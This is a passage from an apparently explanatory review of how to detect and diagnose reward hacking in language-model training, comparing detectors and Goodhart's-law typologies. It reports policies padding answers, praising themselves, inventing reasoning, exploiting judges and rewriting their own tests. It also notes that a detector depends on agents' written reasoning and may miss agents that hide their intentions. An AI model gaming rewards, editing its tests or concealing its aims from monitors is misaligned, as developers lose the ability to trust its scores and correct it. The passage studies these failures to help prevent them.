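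RHDA was less reliable at identifying the cause. In the HealthBench run that rewarded particular words, it identified longer answers as the cause, although its evidence included the favoured phrase "feel free". With a different Qwen model on HealthBench, RHDA located the onset of self-praise to within one step but identified a format template as the cause, so a developer who acted on that explanation would have penalized the wrong feature.

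Wang, Hao and colleagues scored only the timing, so there is no overall accuracy figure for the explanations. Because they also left out the two runs without exploitation, the comparison can't measure how often a detector would raise a false alarm.

### Has anyone tested the four-way diagnosis?

CHERRL comes closest to testing causal Goodhart, because every bonus rewards a feature regardless of whether it improves the answer. It doesn't include runs where the main flaw is noise, unfamiliar answers or a policy that aims at its grader. A method could therefore do well on CHERRL even if it can't tell those causes apart.

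No published experiment appears to have tested a method on runs with each of the four causes to see whether it identifies the right one. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small model for the simpler task of detecting whether an AI agent had cheated on a computer task.

Belenky and colleagues' detector caught 83% of the cheating while wrongly flagging 5% of honest attempts. When they removed the agents' written reasoning from its input, it caught only 9%. A version trained without the reasoning caught 23%. The detector therefore relies heavily on what agents write about their actions, which could make it unreliable for agents that hide their intentions.

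Researchers have already built most of the parts for a four-way test. Wen and colleagues added noise by flipping labels, CHERRL adds credit for a chosen feature, and Højmark and colleagues trained models to please particular parties. An extremal flaw would be easy to add, for example with a bonus only for answers longer than any the starting policy writes. The people making the diagnosis shouldn't know which flaw each run contains. With equal numbers of the four kinds, guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some runs should contain two flaws, and others should have an accurate reward and a faulty evaluation judge, since developers have to recognize those cases too.

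### Would another classification be more useful?

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues sort these failures by what the policy exploits rather than by the four kinds of Goodhart's law. Feature-level exploitation uses surface traits such as length. In representation-level exploitation, the policy takes a shortcut to a rewarded result, for example by guessing an answer and inventing the reasoning. Evaluator-level exploitation targets the judge's weaknesses, and environment-level exploitation changes the tests, tools or logs that the score depends on.

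Engineers can use these levels to decide where to look for a fix. If a coding policy rewrites its own tests, the problem is at the environment level, and the solution is to stop the policy from editing them. Under the four kinds, the same behaviour would be causal, because the policy changes the metric directly, and perhaps adversarial, but an engineer would take longer to find the solution from either label.

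The levels help less in deciding how to repair a reward. Padding is a feature-level problem whether it comes from causal or extremal Goodhart, but a length limit helps mainly with the extremal kind.

In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz treats every Goodhart problem as a mistaken belief about cause and effect. The belief can be wrong about which things affect which (structure), the shape of a relationship (function), or the chance influences on it (randomness). On this view, causal Goodhart is an error about structure and extremal Goodhart is an error about function.

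Mateusz describes regressional Goodhart as an intervention that affects the measure both directly and through the goal. It is not an error of randomness, such as assuming that very large errors are rare when they are fairly common. An engineer who suspected this mistake would study the largest errors.

The typology also distinguishes beliefs that were wrong from the start, beliefs that went out of date, and beliefs that the intervention itself made wrong. This distinction is useful in the invented run. The training judge overrated summaries from the start, so a rewriting test before training would have found the problem. Its trouble with long lists appeared only when the policy began to write them, so the developer needed new labels during training. However, the typology treats adversarial Goodhart as just another change in circumstances, so it gives an engineer no particular reason to test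 what the policy is aiming at.

Majka and El-Mhamdi classify cases by what happens to the goal when optimization becomes extremely strong. In the *benign* case, the goal reaches its maximum even though the metric becomes uninformative. In the *weak* case, the goal stays below its maximum, and in the *strong* case it falls to its minimum. A developer can use this classification to judge whether more optimization is worthwhile, but not to work out what to repair. It also describes a limit that no training run reaches. In the invented run, people's scores fell from 59 to 56, and the decline might level off or continue.

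A developer who compares rewards only by how often they make large errors can choose the worse one. When errors are independent of quality, more frequent large errors make the problem worse. But Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the largest errors tend to occur on the worst answers, and there rarer large errors make it worse. If a developer in that example keeps only cases with a metric above $m$, the average value of the goal eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, where a higher $b$ means that large errors are rarer. Raising the threshold tenfold then divides the average by about 100 if $b$ is 3 and by about 1,000 if $b$ is 4.
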